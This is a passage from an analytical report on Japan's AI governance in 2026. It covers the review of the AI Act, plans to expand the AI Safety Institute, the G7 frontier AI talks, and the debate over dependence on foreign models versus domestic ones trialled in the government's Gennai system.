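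How well the law protects patients will depend on detailed rules that the Personal Information Protection Commission is still writing. In June 2023 the commission told OpenAI not to collect sensitive information without consent, and to delete or disguise any it collected anyway before using it for training. The amendment drops consent as the starting point for this kind of work, but the commission has kept some of its earlier caution. In its October 2026 paper on the coming rules, its staff proposed barring companies from handing over high-risk data that a project does not need if deleting it is technically feasible. This would partly meet the opposition's demands, without requiring every hospital to remove every name.

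### Furukawa and the review of the AI Act

Before Furukawa took office, the government had already decided to review the AI Act. On 10 July 2026 Takaichi promised changes to the Act and related rules so that the government could evaluate high-performance AI, according to the prime minister's office. In the draft basic plan of the same day, the Cabinet Office promised quicker use of Article 16 and continual review of the Act. The draft repeats the LDP's phrase "responsible agile governance", but its governance chapter does not mention the penalties the party wanted the government to consider.

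The review therefore fell to Furukawa, to whom Kihara assigned it at the first meeting of the AI and Digital Reform Promotion Council on 22 October. Kihara set no deadline for it, though he did set one for the AX principles. Furukawa told the council that a working group would study the law, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AI改革会議の初会合議事録、有識者9人の発言判明 AIエージェントの契約や自治体の費用負担* (2026). The government hopes to include AI governance in decisions around June 2027.

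The council also received an issues paper in Furukawa's name, which Akinai described in detail. Its boldest proposals concern old rules. Officials would review requirements for human action or paperwork that unreasonably hold AI back, and would generally favour technology that performs significantly better than people. The government would in principle allow trials that collect data for AI development, provided they were safe. It would also clarify which tasks AI services may perform in fields legally reserved for licensed professionals, and what happens when an AI agent signs a contract its user did not intend.

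Some of this work has begun. In August the police issued new standards for testing walking robots on public roads. The health ministry is considering whether one doctor, instead of at least two, could read the images from local health screenings if accuracy does not fall. Makiko Nakamuro, a Keio University professor on the council, complained that one ministry would promote investment in robots while field trials failed to get permission. She wanted one body clearly in charge when several ministries share responsibility.

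The paper is more cautious about developers' duties. It rejects uniform rules set in advance and favours learning about risks from trials and updating the rules continually. But it also raises the possibility that AI systems could rapidly and repeatedly improve themselves, and the question of whether the state should continuously assess advanced capabilities, as other major countries do. It proposes checking whole systems of AI agents as well as the models inside them. These checks would cover what an agent is allowed to do, how others can identify it and whether it leaves a record of its actions.

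Officials probably drafted much of the paper, so it reveals little about Furukawa's own opinion. His remark about medical AX at his first press conference was about using AI, not restricting it.

The most concrete change would be a larger AISI. Nihon Jiji Shimbun reported that Furukawa is seeking money to bring its staff to about 100. The government needs people who can test advanced models, and the LDP had asked for high and flexible salaries to attract them, with Britain's AI Security Institute as the benchmark. More staff would not give AISI new legal power over companies. It could test models that developers choose to share or that anyone can buy, but a company could still refuse to give it access to an unreleased model.

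Japan also relied on cooperation at the G7's online talks on frontier AI (the most capable models) on 20 October. Hisayuki Fujii, the communications minister, attended for Japan instead of Furukawa. At the previous meeting, in Paris in May, the communications ministry sent a state minister and the Digital Agency sent an official, Vice-Minister Tomiyasu, according to the agency's *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministers' Meeting* (2026).

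The French chair's statement after the October talks named cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and misuse to develop chemical, biological or radiological weapons as risks. Akinai (2026) reported in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* that the ministers discussed safety measures for every stage of development, including before release. They also considered a high-level group to coordinate their response but did not decide to create one. Fujii offered to cooperate on assessing risks and promoted the Hiroshima process. The number of organisations reporting under its voluntary code has grown from 19 to 31 since April 2025, but the number of Japanese companies has stayed at seven.

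So far, Furukawa has mostly extended the light approach. The government takes the dangers of advanced AI more seriously than it did in 2025, but it still responds mainly with more expertise and voluntary cooperation. It also put reforming old rules ahead of AI governance in the council's timetable, even though the cabinet created the council on the premise that the risks of AI would be minimized.

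A legal duty for developers to give the government information about their most capable models would be the clearest sign of a departure from Japan's current approach. George Shishido, a law professor at the University of Tokyo who sits on the council, has asked for a system that draws partly on reports with a legal basis, so that the government can assess dangers and warn the public quickly. The LDP made similar proposals in May. Takaichi's promise to evaluate high-performance AI will be hard to keep if developers can decline to take part.

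## How much Japan may rely on foreign AI

Nearly all developers of the most capable AI models are American or Chinese, so a Japanese government that wants to use AI early has to decide how much to depend on them. Politicians often discuss this as "sovereign AI". In *世界が再注目、実現に動き出すソブリン AI*, Miho Tanabe (2025), a researcher at the Daiwa Institute of Research, defined the term as the ability of a country or company to develop and run AI on its own data and technology, depending as little as possible on outsiders. She linked the renewed interest to worries about data and national security, technical independence, domestic industry, and whether AI suits the culture of the people who use it.

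### What independence could mean

Ministers tend to conflate three aims: keeping government data safe from foreign suppliers and the governments they answer to, being able to switch if a supplier raises its prices or cuts off access, and having capable models made in Japan.

Data is fairly safe when a ministry runs an American model on a cloud service that the Japanese government has approved, if the data centres are in Japan and the contract forbids the supplier to train its models on what officials type. However, American authorities can in some cases order American companies to hand over data they store abroad.

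Whether the ministry can switch depends on how it has built its tools. If staff pick from a menu of several models, replacing one may be easy. If engineers have spent two years adjusting their instructions and agents to a single model, they will have to test everything again. They may also be able to change the model but not the cloud it runs on.

The arrangement does nothing to help Japan make its own models, because the ministry's money and feedback go to an American developer. Using a Japanese model on the same cloud would help, but the model would still stop working if the cloud company withdrew its service. A ministry that relied on a single Japanese supplier could also find it hard to switch to another.

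Gennai runs on the Government Cloud, a group of commercial cloud services that ministries share. According to the Digital Agency's May 2026 slides, users of Gennai's chatbot could choose between Amazon's Nova Lite and three versions of Anthropic's Claude.

### Taira, DeepSeek and OpenAI

In January 2025 the Chinese start-up DeepSeek attracted worldwide attention with a chatbot that rivalled the leading American ones. Reporters asked Taira about it at a press conference on 28 January, according to an AI-written summary of the Digital Agency's record, *平大臣記者会見(令和7年1月28日)* (2025). Four days later, at a lecture in Okinawa, he said the issue was whether DeepSeek properly protected personal information. Asia Business Daily's *Taiwan Followed by Japan Issues Deepfake Warning*, relaying a report by the broadcaster NHK, described his remarks as a request that officials avoid the service until those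 concerns were resolved.

The Personal Information Protection Commission gave more specific reasons on 3 February. According to Hiroshima University's English account of the notice, DeepSeek stored users' data on servers in China, where it was subject to Chinese law. The company's privacy policy was available only in Chinese and English, so many Japanese users could not easily have found this out themselves.

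On 6 February a committee of senior officials warned ministries in writing about DeepSeek but did not ban it. The committee told them to recognise the risks and to consult the government's cybersecurity centre and the Digital Agency before deciding whether to use it, according to *Japanese government agencies warned about generative AI developed by China's Deepseek* (2025), a blog's copy of an NHK report. The agency later published a template for ministries' own AI rules, *〇〇省 生成 AI システム利活用ルール（ひな形 Ver1.0）* (2025), in which it also tells staff to read the DeepSeek notice.

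These reasons all concern data safety. They apply to the service DeepSeek operates, but not necessarily to its models, which anyone can download. A ministry that ran a model on its own servers would not be sending data to China, so the commission's two points about storage and Chinese law would no longer apply. The ministry would still have to consider political bias and hidden flaws.

Taira's agency took a different view of OpenAI. On 2 October 2025, less than three weeks before he left office, the agency and OpenAI announced that they would cooperate. The agency planned to offer its own staff a service based on OpenAI's most advanced models through Gennai. They would also explore developing and testing applications for government, and would promote the Hiroshima AI Process outside the G7. AiSeek's *デジタル庁、職員向け「源内」にOpenAIの最先端LLMを活用したサービスを追加へ* (2026), an AI-written summary of the announcement,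 found no start date or number of users in it.

The summary includes a promise to keep government systems secure, but no explanation of why OpenAI was acceptable when DeepSeek was not. One likely reason is that the United States is Japan's ally. Another is that the agency can set security conditions for a service it arranges itself, but not for a public app. The government had applied this second distinction to American companies too, since its 2023 limits on confidential information covered the public version of ChatGPT.

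Neither reason makes Japan less dependent on foreign AI. Adding OpenAI would give Gennai's users more choice and make it easier to drop one company, but it would not help if the American government restricted all the American companies at once. The addition also seems to have been slow, since the agency's list of models in the Gennai chatbot still included none from OpenAI nearly eight months after the announcement.

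### Matsumoto and the domestic models

Under Matsumoto, who later warned that Japan could become an "AI colony", the agency began using government purchasing to support Japanese developers. It held an open call, selected models in March 2026 and signed contracts with five companies in May. The models were NTT Data's tsuzumi 2, SoftBank's Sarashina3 mini, NEC's cotomi v3, Fujitsu's Takane 32B and PLaMo 2.0 Prime from Preferred Networks, a Tokyo AI company.

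The agency explained its reasons in *Government AI GENAI starts trial use of Domestic Foundation Models*. It wanted models that suit Japanese vocabulary, expressions and cultural values. It also hoped to make Japan more independent in AI by using officials' feedback to improve the models and government orders to give developers steady demand.

The language argument is the easiest to test, because officials write in a formal style with its own conventions and can judge whether a model gets it right. Cultural values are harder to define, and the agency gave no example of a foreign model failing to respect them. The case for steady demand does not depend on domestic models being better today, because government purchases are meant partly as an investment in what those models might become.

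Three of the five models, those from NTT Data, Fujitsu and Preferred Networks, are in a trial on SAKURA Cloud, the only Japanese-developed service in the Government Cloud. The trial was the government's first use of SAKURA Cloud within that system. Using a Japanese cloud matters because a Japanese model on an American one would still depend on an American company to keep running.

The agency planned to have the test environment ready by August and to hold several rounds of tests at the agency and several ministries between September and November 2026. An official asks a question in the Gennai chatbot, sees answers from different models in random order, and picks the better one without knowing which model wrote it. The comparison includes the foreign models already in Gennai. Hiding the names keeps people from favouring a model out of patriotism or because they have heard of it.

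The agency announced the trial before the tests began, so the announcement has no results. People choosing between two chat answers can prefer a fluent one that is wrong. Their choices are also weak evidence of how a model would perform as an agent, and cannot show what happens when a supplier cuts off its service.

The domestic models start with a small share of government use. In the Digital Agency survey that MLex reported in January 2026, about nine in ten of the government bodies using generative AI had general-purpose models from Amazon and Anthropic. The rest said they used models trained for particular administrative tasks or systems that search data before answering, and some of those may also be foreign. The survey predates the choice of domestic models, so it provides a baseline for judging the policy rather than evidence that it failed.

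### From "sovereign AI" to "AI sovereignty"

After leaving the cabinet, Taira returned to the subject as a party politician. He became chair of the LDP's subcommittee on AI and web3 and acting head of the party's digital headquarters, according to *平将明議員、高市内閣下で引き続きAI・Web3の担当者に*, a news brief from the cryptocurrency exchange bitbank. The subcommittee issued the party's May 2026 white paper. Since Taira chaired the subcommittee, it is fair to hold him to the paper's main argument, but colleagues and outside experts also worked on it, and he may not have chosen every proposal.

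The subcommittee heard about both foreign and domestic AI. Eight days after Taira left office, the party's digital policy group met Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Two weeks later NTT presented its language model tsuzumi, which it promoted as a low-cost way to protect Japan's "intelligence", and the economy ministry discussed plans for a domestic general-purpose model.

The English edition of the Liberal Democratic Party's *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026) uses "sovereign AI" for the narrow goal of owning a general-purpose model made in Japan, which the party considers insufficient. The party prefers "AI sovereignty", meaning enough control to keep systems running and to bargain with suppliers. This control would extend to everything AI needs, from chips and electricity to data, cloud services and models. "Domestic production is not an end in itself," the party wrote. Japan would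 build some of this itself and rely on friendly countries for the rest, provided it could find substitutes.

This approach is more useful than demanding Japanese models everywhere, because it focuses on where a supplier could do Japan real harm. In defence, for example, the party accepts that some command systems should connect to allies' software, but wants Japan to control how sensitive data is stored and who can access it. It also worries that foreign self-driving systems will keep improving as they collect more driving data, until Japanese carmakers have no practical alternative.

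The Liberal Democratic Party also wants other countries to depend on Japan. It says Japanese companies have 28 percent of the world market for chipmaking equipment, second only to American companies, and 78 percent of the market for photoresist, a light-sensitive coating used to print circuits. These shares could discourage a foreign government from cutting Japan off, but they would help only slowly if a ministry lost access to its chatbot overnight.

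The white paper presents Gennai as a working example of AI sovereignty, because the agency can choose and run models without depending too much on any one company. The party wants the government to promote the design abroad. But ten days after the white paper came out, two American companies supplied every model in the chatbot. Gennai's design may make it easy to add other companies' models, but its independence will remain mostly theoretical until officials can do their work with one of them.

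### Whether domestic models can be good enough

The main objection to domestic models is that they may lag behind the best foreign ones. Officials would then get worse drafts and have to correct more mistakes, which would undermine the reason for using AI. The white paper acknowledges that Japan is far behind the leading countries in AI investment. Some of the models chosen for Gennai are also fairly small. The "32B" in Takane's name stands for 32 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Small models are cheaper to run but usually do less well on difficult tasks.

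The party's first reply is that Japan should insist on independence only where it matters most, and use the best technology from anywhere in the world for general purposes. This makes sense for a company choosing a tool to write advertisements, but it is less helpful for Gennai. The party counts public administration among the fields that need independence, yet much of what officials do with AI is ordinary work such as summarising documents, so a ministry would have to decide task by task which uses need independence.

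Another reply is to specialise. The party argues that AI for a particular industry depends heavily on that industry's data, rules and working methods, so a country that started late can still compete. Gennai's tool for translating between Japanese and English is a modest example. It uses a Preferred Networks model, which runs inside the Government Cloud without sending the text elsewhere. But the party concedes that future general-purpose models might replace specialised ones, so it says Japan has to move quickly.

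Japan is also trying to catch up directly. The economy ministry has 387.3 billion yen in its fiscal 2026 budget to develop a model for robots and other machines, nearly 90 times the budget of the Digital Agency's programme for government AI. The party wants this project to produce a base for AI agents by 2027 that matches the top models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used measure of overall performance. The top models will keep improving, so a Japanese model that reached today's best score in 2027 could still be well behind. The digital minister has a limited part in this effort, as one of the customers for models that the economy minister pays to develop.

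The most convincing reply is that a domestic model can be worth having as a reserve, even if it stays behind foreign ones. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release for security reasons, as the white paper notes in its discussion of cyberattacks. The company may well have been right, but its decision shows that a foreign developer can choose who gets its best technology. A weaker Japanese model would let officials keep working if they lost access to a better one. Ministries would first have to test it with their own documents and tools, and they would have to keep paying for it while mostly using another model.

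### Furukawa's choice

The policy was largely in place when Furukawa took office. In July 2026 the Cabinet Office had adopted the party's term "AI sovereignty" and made it an aim of the draft second basic plan, along with developing and evaluating AI in light of Japanese culture. As minister for AI strategy, Furukawa is now responsible for that aim, but he has said little publicly about his own views on foreign and domestic models.

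Others discussed the issue at the October meeting of the council he chairs with Kihara. Akio Yamaguchi, the chairman of IBM Japan and head of a leading business association, compared AI to oil and critical minerals. Nihon Jiji Shimbun reported that he divided AI into applications, models, data, computing power, and data centres with their electricity supply. For each, he wanted Japan to combine domestic development, a wider range of suppliers and cooperation with other countries. Yutaka Matsuo, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, listed 11 goals for 2030, including keeping the ability to develop AI in Japan.

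Officials have said less about how much money or quality they would give up to use domestic AI. The Digital Agency has promised to assess the usefulness, reliability and cost-effectiveness of the domestic models and SAKURA Cloud, and to use the findings when it considers what to buy from April 2027. If officials prefer the American models in the blind tests, Furukawa will have to decide how much worse a Japanese model can be before the government shouldn't buy it.
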